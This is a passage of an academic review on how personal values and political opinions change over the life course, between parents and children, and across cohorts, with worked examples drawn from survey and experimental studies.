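In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used much longer studies to challenge the view that adults rarely change. He analysed 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six surveys in five countries, some of which followed people for more than thirty years. He modelled each person's path as a straight line with its own starting point and slope. He argues that early experiences have lasting effects but that people keep adapting as they take on new roles, such as spouse or parent.

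A model in which adults make lasting changes fitted best for 297 of the measures in Lersch's study, and a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that people in the study typically changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. It also notes that Lersch did not measure life events directly. His results therefore show that adults make lasting changes, but not that marriage or a new job causes them.

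Edelmann and his co-authors, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, tried to settle the dispute by measuring how much people change instead of whether they do. They divided the differences in people's answers into stable differences between people, lasting changes within people, and temporary fluctuation or error. Leaving out the last part:

share due to lasting change = lasting change / (lasting change + stable differences)

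If stable differences make up 60 percent of all variation and lasting changes make up 6 percent, lasting changes are 6 / 66, or about 9 percent, of the two combined. Across 609 measures from seven surveys, the median share was close to this, at 9.4 percent, and the highest was 26 percent. On most questions in the American survey, the share was lower among college graduates than among other people. College may help people settle their views, but people who go to college may also have had firmer views beforehand.

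These figures do not prove that values are fixed early in life, because "stable differences" include the lasting effects of everything that happened before a person's first interview. For a woman who joins a survey at 50, that includes three decades of adult life.

In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) directly tested the effect of life events on political views. He used four long-running surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study marriage, the first child, the end of a marriage, the first job, unemployment and retirement. For each event, he compared changes in the views of people who had gone through it with changes in the views of similar people who had not.

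The median effect was 0.01 on 40 political measures that ran from 0 to 1. Of the 240 estimates, 43 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 12, so some events probably did matter a little. Starting work had the largest effects. After starting work, people trusted others less, and their answers to some questions about immigrants shifted by 0.08 to 0.10. Since most people start work young, this exception is as consistent with the idea of impressionable years as with Lersch's account. The study covered only political views, so family events could still change other values more.

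Money also seems to have little effect on politics late in life. Ahlskog and Brännlund (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Patrimonial Voting*, studied Swedish twins aged 51 to 66. Wealthier people tend to support the right, but comparisons within pairs of identical twins suggested that earlier research had greatly overstated the effect of wealth. Much of the link came from the environment the twins shared. Living through a recession at 20 may therefore affect a person's politics more than their wealth at 55 does, although a recession affects much more than personal finances.

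### An event that divided a cohort

Most of these studies focus on how much people change, with little about the direction. Ryder warned that new cohorts make change possible but do not determine its direction. Mannheim likewise thought that a generation could contain opposing groups, which respond differently to the same events.

Keskintürk's 2026 working paper tests this with the killing of George Floyd, a Black man, by a white police officer in Minneapolis in May 2020. Between 15 and 26 million people joined the protests that followed. Keskintürk expected young people to react more strongly and for longer, because they have fewer existing opinions to compete with new ideas. He also expected people to accept mainly the ideas that suited their party. He therefore expected older people, and young people whose party rejected the protesters' message, to return soon to their previous views.

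He studied non-Hispanic white Americans, who he thought were more likely to be shocked by the killing than to see it as confirming long experience. His main source was a survey of about 6,250 people a week from mid-2019 to the end of 2020. The table shows how far average opinion moved against the police after the killing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Shift against the police |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0.12 |
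| Aged 25 to 34 | 0.06 |
| Aged 35 to 49 | 0.03 |
| Aged 50 and over | 0.02 |
| Democrats aged 18 to 24 | 0.19 |
| Independents aged 18 to 24 | 0.12 |
| Republicans aged 18 to 24 | 0.01 |

The age pattern fits the impressionable years hypothesis. The youngest people shifted by 0.12, or 0.36 standard deviations, which would take an adult about fifty years at the average rate in Lersch's study. But the gap between young Democrats and young Republicans grew by 0.18, more than the 0.10 gap that opened between the youngest people and those over 50.

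Young Republicans' views of the police became more negative at first, by 0.07, but then moved back. Young Democrats and Independents kept their more negative views until the survey ended half a year later, while the smaller changes among older people faded. In a second survey, on whether the police made people feel safe, the gap between younger and older people was about as large in 2022 as in 2020.

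A third survey interviewed the same people in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Between 2016 and 2020, ratings of the police fell 15 points more among Democrats under 30 than among older Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2024 the difference was still 11 points. Among Republicans the differences were 8 and 2 points, neither statistically significant. This is good evidence that the change among young Democrats lasted, but weak evidence that the parties differed, because the published standard errors imply that the 7-point difference between them in 2020 could easily be chance. The evidence that young Democrats and young Republicans diverged therefore comes mainly from the larger surveys.

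Keskintürk also checked other explanations. The results changed little when he compared young and older people with similar news habits, and young people in areas with many protests did not react differently from those elsewhere. But the pandemic and the 2020 election could still have affected age groups differently. His theory does not explain why Independents changed, since they have no party to follow. Four years is also too short to show that the young will keep these views for life.

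The findings show a limit of the running tally. It gives everyone of the same age, race and region the same score for the same events, so it can capture a cohort's average shift but not a split within it. In *A Generational Voting Model for Forecasting the 2020 American Presidential Election*, the model's creators, Auerbach, Ghitza and Gelman (2020), questioned whether generations remain comparable when politics is so polarised.

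Parents may influence how an event divides their children's generation. Many young people share their parents' party, so the children of Democrats and the children of Republicans may have drawn different lessons from the same protests. If so, an event can both widen the gap between generations and preserve differences between families. Keskintürk did not have the parents' answers, so he could not test this.

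## When children change their parents' views

A young Democrat who turned against the police in 2020 may have persuaded her father to do the same. A survey a year later would have shown that they agreed, and researchers might well have concluded that he had influenced her. A correlation between parents' and children's views has no direction, so a single survey can't show who influenced whom. To study reverse socialization, in which children influence their parents, researchers follow both generations over time or look for something that changes the child but doesn't reach the parent directly.

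### Questioning both generations twice

Maratia and Crocetti, who questioned Italian families twice, used a cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations:

- child's second answer = a × child's first answer + b × parent's first answer
- parent's second answer = c × parent's first answer + d × child's first answer

Here b measures the parent's influence on the child, and d measures the child's influence on the parent. The equations control for each person's own first answer, because otherwise a resemblance that already existed would look like new influence.

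As the first section mentioned, influence seemed to run only from fathers to adolescents. With all scores in standard deviations, parents' influence on adolescents (b) was 0.19 for fathers and 0.06 for mothers, and adolescents' influence on parents (d) was 0.05 for fathers and 0.06 for mothers. Chance could explain every figure except the 0.19. Fathers' influence was 0.28 among adolescents who felt well supported by their fathers and zero among the rest.

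Left-wing fathers were an exception to the one-way pattern. Children's earlier attitudes predicted left-wing fathers' later attitudes at 0.21, compared with −0.09 for right-wing fathers. Mothers' politics made no such difference. Maratia and Crocetti suggest that left-wing fathers are more open to their children's views. But they compared families on eight characteristics, with several paths for each, so a difference of this size could have appeared somewhere by chance.

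The main weakness of a cross-lagged model is that it can show influence where there is none. Suppose parents and children never change their minds and never influence each other, but their true positions correlate at 0.50 because they share genes and a neighbourhood. If their answers have a reliability of 0.81 for parents and 0.64 for children, any parent's answer will correlate with any child's answer at 0.36. The model then gives:

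- apparent influence of parents = (0.36 − 0.64 × 0.36) / (1 − 0.36²) = 0.15
- apparent influence of children = (0.36 − 0.81 × 0.36) / (1 − 0.36²) = 0.08

The child's first answer imperfectly reflects the child's real view, and the parent's answer provides some of the missing information. Parents seem about twice as influential as children only because the children's answers contain more random error.

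Noise is unlikely to explain the whole result for Italian fathers. Their first answers correlated with their children's at only 0.17, and noise alone would have produced an apparent influence well below that. However, the model also leaves out anything that happened before the first interview, by which time the adolescents had lived with their parents for about 15 years.

### Civics lessons and voting

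Experiments can avoid these problems. If a school teaches something to only some children, and those children's parents change their views more than the other parents do, the influence probably came through the children.

Kids Voting USA is a civics curriculum that American schools teach in the weeks before an election. Students debate the issues, analyse political advertisements and encourage people to vote. Michael McDevitt and Steven Chaffee evaluated it in San Jose, California, in the 1990s. They found that it led students to start political conversations at home, which made their parents more interested in politics. This "trickle-up influence" was strongest in poorer families.

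McDevitt, Kiousis and colleagues (2003), in *The Civic Bonding of School and Family*, tried to repeat these findings with 559 student-parent pairs in Arizona, Colorado and Florida after the 2002 election. They asked students which of ten activities they had done and used the total as a measure of exposure to the curriculum, rather than assigning students to it at random. The table shows how many standard deviations higher each outcome was when exposure was one standard deviation higher.

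| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Talk with parents, as students reported it | 0.32 |
| Talk with children, as parents reported it | 0.09 |
| Parents' talk with friends about politics | 0.18 |
| Strength of parents' opinions | 0.18 |
| Strength of parents' attachment to a party | 0.11 |
| Parents' political knowledge | 0.01 |
| Whether parents voted in 2002 | 0.02 |

Students with more exposure to the lessons reported much more political talk at home, but their parents reported only slightly more. Students who enjoy politics may remember more lessons and more conversations. Such differences in memory are less likely to explain the effects on parents, because parents and students answered separately. Five of the 17 parental outcomes were significantly related to exposure that year, when chance alone would produce about one. But the researchers had no interviews from before the election,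 so some of these parents may already have held strong opinions.

Even if the effects are real, they don't show that parents adopted their children's views. The survey measured how strongly parents held their opinions, not whether those opinions had moved towards their children's. A father who argues with his daughter about an election may become more convinced that he is right.

McDevitt and Kiousis (2006), in *Experiments in Political Socialization*, followed 491 of the families for two more years. Conversations that the curriculum prompted in 2002 predicted parents' attention to news, volunteering and activism in 2004. *Education for Deliberative Democracy* (2004), an earlier report on the project, describes such parents as getting a second chance at citizenship.

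Immigrant parents may have more to learn from their children than most parents do. In group discussions at two Florida high schools, students from immigrant families told McDevitt and colleagues that they translated and explained political news for their parents. Some said their parents' votes depended on research the children had done. These students had volunteered to talk about politics, so they were probably unusually interested in it. In the Italian survey, adolescents with a migrant background had no clear influence on their parents, but the survey included only about 106 of them.

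The best evidence that children affect whether their parents vote comes from Denmark, where people can vote from 18 and registration is automatic. In *Trickle-Up Political Socialization*, Dahlgaard compared parents whose child was just old enough to vote with parents whose child was just too young. The two groups should otherwise be very similar. Across four elections, turnout was 2.8 percentage points higher among parents whose child could vote. Without a newly eligible child, about 25 percent of parents would have stayed at home, so having one brought roughly one in nine of those parents to the polls.

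American records show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. The Sandra Day O'Connor Institute (2023) linked school, birth and voting records for more than 580,000 students. Education Week's *Children's Voting Habits Could Influence Their Parents' Political Participation* (2023) reports that when a child voted in the first presidential election open to them, their mother was more likely to vote in the next one. The link was stronger for children of colour and for those who qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. But an event that interested the whole family in politics could have led both mother and child to vote. Neither the Danish nor the American records show whether anyone's political views changed.

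### A climate curriculum in North Carolina

Lawson et al. (2019) tested whether children can change what their parents think. They randomly assigned middle school science teachers in coastal North Carolina either to teach a climate curriculum or to continue with their usual lessons. Fifteen teachers stayed for the full two years. The curriculum had four classroom activities and a local field project, and students also interviewed a parent about changes in the weather. The researchers contacted parents only through surveys.

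The analysis covered 238 families with a child aged 10 to 14. Parents and children rated their concern about climate change on a scale from −8 to +8 at the beginning and end of the school year. Concern rose by 2.05 points more among children who had the lessons than among those who did not. Among parents of children who had the lessons, it rose by 4.29 points more than among the other parents.

Conservative parents and fathers were the least concerned about climate change at the start, and their concern rose the most. Concern also rose more among parents of daughters than among parents of sons. Lawson et al. suggest that parents trust their children enough to listen to them on a subject where they would dismiss other people. They also mention Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman who changed his mind about climate change because of his son.

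The overall effect is more convincing than these differences between groups. Lawson et al. report the differences as statistically significant, but the relevant coefficients in their results table are only 1.1 to 1.8 times their standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2.

It is also unclear how the lessons affected parents. Lawson et al. conclude that the lessons did so entirely by making the children more concerned. Yet parents changed about twice as much as their children. When the researchers held the child's change constant, parents in the curriculum group still gained 1.57 points more than other parents. The interview may have made parents think about the weather whether or not the child was worried about it. Parents would then have changed because they talked with their child, without adopting the child's opinion.

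The randomised trial was small, with only fifteen teachers, and all of them taught the curriculum in the second year, so that year had no control group. The surveys also ended with the school year. The trial is good evidence that children can raise their parents' concern when a curriculum is designed for this purpose, but it doesn't show how long the change lasts or how often it happens without such lessons.

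### Do daughters change their parents' politics?

Parents cannot normally choose a child's sex, so comparing parents of daughters with parents of sons resembles an experiment. A father might start to care more about equal pay once he has a daughter, or she might persuade him later.

Several studies found that daughters influence their parents' views. In 2008 Ebonya Washington reported that members of the US Congress with more daughters cast more liberal votes, especially on reproductive rights. Adam Glynn and Maya Sen found that federal appeals judges with daughters ruled in a feminist direction more often in cases about gender, but were not significantly more liberal across all cases.

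Studies of ordinary parents contradicted each other. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found in 2010 that having daughters made British parents more left-wing, while Dalton Conley and Emily Rauscher found in 2013 that American parents with daughters were more Republican.

Lee and Conley (2014) looked for an explanation in *Does the Gender of Offspring Affect Parental Political Orientation?* One problem is that many studies counted all of a parent's daughters, although parents decide when to stop having children. Suppose 100 liberal and 100 conservative couples each have two children, and 25 couples on each side have two girls. If 15 of those conservative couples have a third child in the hope of a boy, the two-child families with two girls will include 25 liberal couples but only 10 conservative ones. Daughters would then seem to make parents liberal even though nobody had changed their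 mind.

Lee and Conley avoided this by looking only at the sex of the oldest child. They used surveys from 36 countries and included parents whose oldest child was under 17. In the table, positive numbers mean that parents with a first-born daughter were further to the right. The 95 percent ranges are approximate and come from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Parents | Effect of a first-born daughter | 95% range |
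|---|---|---|---|
| Party, United States (−3 to 3) | 5,164 | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 |
| Party, United Kingdom (−3 to 3) | 998 | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.31 |
| Ideology, United States (−100 to 100) | 4,651 | 1.0 | −1.5 to 3.6 |
| Ideology, 35 other countries (−100 to 100) | 46,375 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 1.0 |

None of the effects differs significantly from zero. The last row is the most informative, because it rules out an average shift of more than about one point on a 200-point scale. The British sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

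The American data also suggest how the conflicting results arose. Parents with a first-born daughter were significantly more Republican in 1994, the year Conley and Rauscher studied, but significantly more Democratic in 2002 and 2004. Small samples produce such swings by chance, and journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one.

The null result does not refute the findings on legislators and judges, which mainly concerned women's issues. Lee and Conley note that a parent can change their mind about one such issue without changing party. But they add that liberal districts may prefer candidates who have daughters, a possibility that weakens the findings on officials.

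None of these studies directly tests whether children persuade their parents. A father can become more concerned about women's rights while his daughter is still a baby, too young to persuade him. Lee and Conley also left out parents whose oldest child was 17 or over, although children that age are more likely to have their own political opinions to argue for.

### Parents who catch up with their children

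Even a small influence from children can noticeably raise a parent-child correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.40, entirely because parents influenced their children. Each parent then moves a tenth of the way towards the child's position, measured in standard deviations:

new correlation = (0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1) / √(0.9² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.40) = 0.49

A researcher who surveyed the families only after this change would overstate the parents' influence by more than a fifth.

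Some of the resemblance in such surveys is therefore probably due to parents adopting their children's views, but how much is unknown. The climate trial shows that parents' attitudes can change quickly, but the Italian survey found little sign of such change over an ordinary year, and most adults change their views slowly. Children probably have more influence on newer issues than on party loyalties that their parents have held for decades. The experiments measured concern about one issue, interest in politics and voting, so they are not evidence that children change their parents' deeper values.

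Children's influence on their parents is less of a problem when researchers compare adult children's views with what their parents said many years earlier, as Jennings and colleagues did with the parents' answers from 1965. It is more of a problem when both generations answer in the same year. For example, the growing agreement about school prayer in the Michigan project may partly come from parents who moved towards their children's views.

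Parents and children sometimes agree because the parents have given up their earlier views. For example, a mother may come to share her son's concern about climate change, which makes their answers match more closely.

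## Why weak family resemblance can go with a stable population

When parents come round to their children's views, families agree more, but the population's views have changed. Conversely, two generations can look alike as groups even though many children differ from their own parents. Jennings and Niemi found this when they asked the students and parents of 1965 to rate eight social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They reported the results in *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values* (1966), an earlier version of their 1968 article. The table gives the results for five of the groups.

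| Group | Parents' average | Students' average | Parent-child correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southerners | 66 | 62 | 0.30 |
| Labour unions | 60 | 60 | 0.28 |
| White people | 84 | 83 | 0.19 |
| Protestants | 84 | 79 | 0.15 |
| Big business | 64 | 63 | 0.12 |

Over all eight groups, the two generations' averages differed by only 2.2 points, and their ratings were about equally spread out. Yet the highest correlation between parents and children was 0.36, for Catholics. Jennings and Niemi called this "rather startling".

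Their figures for party show how this can happen. In 3.6 percent of all pairs, a Democratic parent had a Republican child, and in 3.4 percent a Republican parent had a Democratic child, so these changes almost cancelled out. The main difference between the generations was that more students were independents. If later generations kept changing at the same rates, the population would settle at about 41 percent Democrats, 39 percent independents and 20 percent Republicans, close to the students' own figures of 43, 36 and 21 percent. Those shares would then stay the same, even though about 42 percent of children in every generation would differ from their parent.

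### A population that stays the same

The same thing can happen with values that people hold to different degrees. Suppose regard for tradition has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and each child's score follows this rule:

child = average + r × (parent − average) + new variation

Here r is the parent-child correlation. New variation is everything that makes a child differ from what the parent's score would predict, including the other parent, friends and chance. If r is 0.3, the children of parents who score 10 will average 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2. Their grandchildren will average 6.36 and their great-grandchildren 6.11. The correlation with the original ancestor shrinks just as fast:

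- child = 0.3
- grandchild = 0.3² = 0.09
- great-grandchild = 0.3³ = 0.027

With a correlation of 0.027, a person and a particular great-grandparent fall on the same side of the average 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

It might seem that everyone must end up near 6. But new variation also produces children with very high or low scores, many of them from ordinary families. The spread stays the same from one generation to the next if:

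variance of new variation = (1 − r²) × variance of parents' scores

In the example, the parents' variance is 2² = 4. Differences between parents contribute 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 to the children's variance, so new variation must contribute 0.91 × 4 = 3.64 to keep the total at 4. As many people score 10 as before, but their parents scored only 7.2 on average. If new variation contributed half as much, 1.82, the population's variance would fall to about 2 within two generations, and strong traditionalists would become rare.

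A strong family resemblance, on the other hand, doesn't prevent a population from changing. Suppose r is 0.9, but something lowers every child's score by one point, or half a standard deviation:

child = (parents' average − 1) + 0.9 × (parent − parents' average) + new variation

The next table compares the two cases after three generations.

| | r = 0.3, no shift | r = 0.9, with a shift |
|---|---|---|
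| Correlation with a great-grandparent | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Population average | 6 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 |
| Share of people who score above 6 | 50% | 7% |

In the second population, people from traditional families are still much more traditional than their neighbours. But few of them value tradition as much as the average person did three generations earlier.

### Values that nearly everyone shares

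Correlations can also be very low for values that almost every child adopts. Suppose 98 percent of parents reject cruelty, and 98 percent of children do so whatever their parents think. Parent and child will agree in 96 percent of families, but the correlation will be zero, because the few parents who accept cruelty are no more likely than others to have children who accept it. By contrast, if a country is evenly split between two parties and 75 percent of children support their parent's party, the correlation is 0.50, although parent and child agree in fewer families.

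Careless answers also lower the measured correlation between parents and children more when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 1 percent of parents accept cruelty, all their children do too, and no other children do. The true correlation is 1. If 2 percent of people in each generation tick the wrong box by accident, the measured correlation falls to about 0.32, because there are about twice as many mistaken acceptances as real ones. On an evenly split question, the same mistakes would lower it only to 0.92.

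Jennings and Niemi wrote that weak correlations are fairly good evidence that parents pass on little. This is reasonable for opinions on which parents differ, but not for opinions that nearly everyone shares. They deliberately left out basic loyalty to the political system, one of the attitudes Americans were most likely to share.

Hess and Torney, who ranked schools above families, thought families mainly support attitudes that most people already hold, such as attachment to their country. If they were right, the correlations from 1965 don't capture much of what families do. But children may also learn to love their country at school, and a correlation near zero can't show whether school or family taught them.

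Widespread agreement may partly explain the low correlations for white people and Protestants, since both generations rated these groups very warmly. It can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for big business was even lower and its ratings were much cooler. Jennings and Niemi suggested that people rarely thought of white people, Protestants or big business as distinct political groups, so parents had little reason to talk about them.

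### The common ranking of basic values

People around the world broadly agree on which basic values matter most. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the ten values in general population samples from 13 countries, some covering only one city or region. On average, people ranked them in this order:

1. Benevolence
2. Self-direction and universalism (tied)
4. Security
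5. Conformity
6. Achievement
7. Hedonism
8. Stimulation
9. Tradition
10. Power

They then correlated each country's ten ratings with the average ratings in the other countries. The average correlation was 0.92, and the lowest, for Chile, was 0.80. The averages were similar in samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries (0.90) and 19,000 students in 54 countries (0.91).

Africa was the main exception, with average correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black Africans in these samples valued conformity most and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Some of the African data were unreliable, which probably lowered the correlations, but the more reliable samples showed the same order.

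Two groups can rank values similarly and still disagree about how much each one matters. The average ratings of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. For example, teachers cared more about tradition and security, and students cared more about pleasure and excitement.

Agreement between countries is only indirect evidence that values are stable over time. If each country's ranking of values had drifted freely for centuries, countries with such different histories would probably not have nearly the same ranking today. But modern schools or mass media could also have made the rankings more alike recently.

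Repeated surveys, such as the World Values Survey, are better suited to testing stability. They can show whether countries keep their relative positions, such as whether the most religious countries in one decade are still the most religious in the next. But like a parent-child correlation, this measure can miss a change that everyone shares. Kashima describes Ronald Inglehart's theory that societies care less about economic security and more about self-expression as they grow richer. If all countries grew richer at the same pace and responded in the same way, their values would change everywhere while their order stayed the same.

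### What could hold an average in place

The model above assumes that the average stays at 6 but doesn't explain why. Suppose an event moves one generation's average half a standard deviation away from 6. If something keeps pulling people back towards 6, and r is 0.3, the next generation's average will be 0.15 standard deviations away and the one after that 0.045. If children are instead pulled towards their parents' average, whatever it is, the change will be permanent. The parent-child correlation is the same in both cases, so a survey of two generations can't show which is happening.

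If a population's average moves by about 0.1 standard deviations in a random direction each generation and nothing pulls it back, after 25 generations it will typically be about 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 standard deviations from where it started. With a pull towards a fixed average, the typical distance stays at about 0.1.

Institutions could provide such a pull by teaching every generation the same thing. The 1965 data on political cynicism are consistent with this. On a six-point scale, 21 percent of parents but only 5 percent of students were in the most cynical category, and students' trust in government depended little on their parents'. Jennings and Niemi thought schools had used patriotic ceremonies and uncritical lessons to give students a trusting view of government, but this was only an interpretation, because they didn't compare students who had received different lessons. They also expected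 cynicism to rise sharply once the students entered the adult world, so even if schools give young people similar views, those views may not last.

A common human nature could keep some priorities similar everywhere. In an explanation they call tentative, Schwartz and Bardi argue that every society needs people who cooperate with those close to them, work hard and solve problems, and have some freedom to satisfy their own desires. They consider cooperation the most important of these needs, which would explain why benevolence ranks first.

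They also tested whether countries had become similar by borrowing values from their neighbours. If so, countries should resemble others in their region more than the world as a whole. Outside Africa, the correlations within regions were only 0.01 higher on average. This makes borrowing between neighbours an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out influences that reach the whole world. The African ranking also suggests that human nature allows more than one order of priorities.

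A population's values may also stay stable because people learn from the group around them. In his review of how cultures change, Kashima notes that learners tend to adopt what most people in their group do. Suppose each child looks at three random adults and adopts the view that at least two of them hold. A view with 60 percent support would rise to 65 percent in the next generation and to about 90 percent after four. This would protect a widely shared value from being lost by chance. It doesn't explain stable disagreement, because the majority would keep growing until almost nobody disagreed, unless minority parents made a greater effort to pass on their views, as they do in Bisin and Verdier's model. The general tendency Kashima describes is also not direct evidence that this kind of learning has kept any particular country's values stable.

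### Grandparents and great-grandparents

The simple model predicts that the grandparent-grandchild correlation is only the square of the parent-child correlation. Lindgren and Oskarsson (2022), in *The Perpetuity of the Past*, tested this for voting, using Swedish records from five elections between 1970 and 2018 that covered up to four generations of the same families. People resembled their grandparents and great-grandparents considerably more than the model predicts.

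One explanation is that whether someone votes is an imperfect sign of a more lasting trait, such as a sense of civic duty. A dutiful woman may miss an election because she is ill, but still pass on her sense of duty to her son. The economic historian Gregory Clark has proposed a model of this kind for wealth and social status:

- behaviour = underlying trait + chance
- child's trait = λ × parent's trait + new variation

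Here λ is the correlation between the parent's trait and the child's. If the trait accounts for a share R of the differences in behaviour, the correlation between people n generations apart is R × λⁿ. For example, if R is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, parents and children correlate at 0.30, as in the simple model, but the resemblance then fades more slowly:

| Relative | Simple model | Underlying trait |
|---|---|---|
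| Parent | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Grandparent | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The resemblance fades more slowly because chance affects what researchers observe but not what parents pass on. Even so, a correlation of 0.11 means one great-grandparent's behaviour accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences between people.

Grandparents could also influence their grandchildren directly. To separate this influence from genetic influence, Lindgren and Oskarsson studied adoptees and people born after their grandparents had died. They found evidence of both genetic and social influence. Studying people born after their grandparents had died doesn't isolate genes completely, because the grandparents had usually raised the parents. The link between grandparents' and grandchildren's voting was also stronger when the parents did not vote, so grandparents who voted may have partly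 made up for parents who didn't.

Voting is a behaviour, but religiousness shows a similar pattern. In the three-generation Californian families described earlier, the religiousness of grandparents and grandchildren correlated at about 0.22, above the 0.12 expected if grandparents had influenced grandchildren only through the parent. Clark's model could explain the whole gap if R were about 0.6, which would mean that chance and measurement error caused 40 percent of the differences in religiousness scores. Forty percent seems high for a score that combined four measures. Grandparents therefore probably had some direct influence, or belonged to the same religious community as their grandchildren.

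Parents may be a more important link between generations for everyday habits. *Intergenerational transmission of pro-environmental behaviors*, based on a national survey of young American adults and their parents, found strong associations between grandparents' and grandchildren's behaviour. For most of the behaviours, the parents' behaviour accounted for a significant part of the association.

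## How values drift from one cohort to the next

A population's average values can shift even when families pass on their values well. New generations that start out slightly different may replace older ones (cohort replacement), or adults of all ages may change their minds (change within cohorts). Researchers who study public opinion over decades separate these two sources of change.

### Dividing a change into two parts

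Suppose 2 percent of adults die each year and the same number of young people take their place. If support for a policy is 40 percentage points higher among the newcomers than among those who die, then:

yearly change from replacement = 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points

The newcomers are about 18, and most of those who die are in their seventies or eighties, so they are roughly two generations apart. A 40-point gap between them therefore requires parents and children to differ by only about 20 points on average.

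Now suppose that some of the surviving adults also change their minds over ten years.

| | Share of adults | Support at the start | Support ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest adults, who die during the decade | 20% | 20% | |
| Adults who live through the decade | 80% | 50% | 55% |
| Young people who reach adulthood | 20% | | 60% |
| All adults at the time | | 44% | 56% |

The rise of 12 points has two parts:

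- replacement = 0.2 × 60 − 0.2 × 20 = 8
- change within cohorts = 0.8 × (55 − 50) = 4

In *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, Keskintürk (2026) gives the formula for any number of cohorts. It has a third term, usually small, for cohorts whose size and opinions change at the same time. He applies the formula to Americans' support for laws against interracial marriage, which fell from 37 percent in the early 1970s to 16 percent in the early 1990s. His figures add up to a fall of about 11 points from replacement and about 9 from change within cohorts. Replacement produced nearly all of the decline between the late 1970s and early 1980s, but change within cohorts produced most of it between the late 1980s and early 1990s.

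The formula assumes that people in the same cohort die, migrate and answer surveys at the same rates whatever their opinions. If religious people live longer than others, for example, an ageing cohort will become more religious on average even if nobody changes their mind. The formula would wrongly count this as a change of opinion.

### Same-sex relationships in the United States

American opinion on same-sex relationships changed much faster than cohort replacement alone could explain. In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) used a General Social Survey question on whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong, because the survey did not ask about same-sex marriage until the late 1980s. The share who answered "not wrong at all" was 11.8 percent in 1973, 13.6 percent in 1990 and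 58.3 percent in 2018. At 0.8 points a year, the rise after 1990 would have taken 56 years instead of 28.

Kranjac and Wagmiller divided the change with a method by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, which fits straight-line trends to survey year and birth year:

- change within cohorts = trend per survey year × number of years
- replacement = difference per birth year × rise in the average birth year

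From 2002 to 2018, acceptance rose by 1.31 points a year within cohorts, and each later birth year added 0.56 points. Change within cohorts therefore contributed 1.31 × 16 = 21.0 points. The average birth year rose by about 14.6 years, so the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones contributed 0.56 × 14.6 = 8.2 points. The table gives the results for each period in percentage points. The parts don't add up exactly to the total because the real trends were not straight lines.

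| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 |

Before 1991, younger cohorts were already more accepting than older ones, but each cohort became less accepting over time, so the average hardly moved. After 1991, cohorts became more accepting over time, so change within cohorts and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones both raised the average. Even then, replacement added only about half a point a year, less than in the example above.

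Part of the replacement effect reflects other differences between cohorts. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for education, churchgoing, political views and several other characteristics, their estimate of the replacement effect for the whole period fell by 46 percent. They suggest that adults changed their minds because more gay people came out, campaigners began to speak of civil rights instead of morality, and states legalised same-sex marriage. The timing fits these explanations, but they did not test them.

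*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) found that from 1988 to 2018, views on same-sex marriage differed as much between cohorts as between survey years.

### Inglehart's silent revolution

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed the best-known theory of slow change between cohorts. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people who grow up with war and hardship continue to put security first, while those who grow up in peace and prosperity care more about "postmaterialist" goals such as self-expression. In *Generations and political change*, Van der Brug and Kritzinger (2025) explain that the theory depends on values staying fairly stable after the impressionable years. A society would then keep changing for decades after it became rich, as post-war cohorts replaced older ones. Van der Brug and Kritzinger compare this change to a diesel engine,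 which starts slowly but runs for a long time.

American surveys give the theory some support. Hout analysed 283 General Social Survey questions, each asked at least four times over at least twenty years between 1972 and 2018. Recent cohorts were more liberal than the oldest on 62 percent of the questions about opinions and attitudes, and more conservative on 5 percent. Americans also came to value obedience in children less and independent thinking more, which is close to what Inglehart meant by self-expression.

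However, some of the gap between younger and older people may exist because people's values change as they age. Van der Brug and Kritzinger point out that replacing older generations with younger ones would then change little, and that rich countries could even become more conservative as their populations age.

The timing of change also fits the theory imperfectly. According to *Explaining Societal Shifts in Victim Blaming and Perpetrator Culpability for Sexual Violence*, much of the liberalisation of British views on gender and sexuality since 1983 happened in the last 15 years or so, and authoritarianism barely changed between 1986 and 2011. Replacement should have produced steadier change. In the United States, each cohort up to those born in 1966 was less likely than the one before to think that men should earn the money while women stay at home, but cohorts born since then hold very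 similar views. If prosperity drove the change, it isn't obvious why it stopped with the 1966 cohort.

### Topics that are hard to discuss

Replacement may matter more for some subjects than for others. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, tested this with 56 questions from the World Values Survey in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States between 1981 and 2020. For each question in each country, they calculated:

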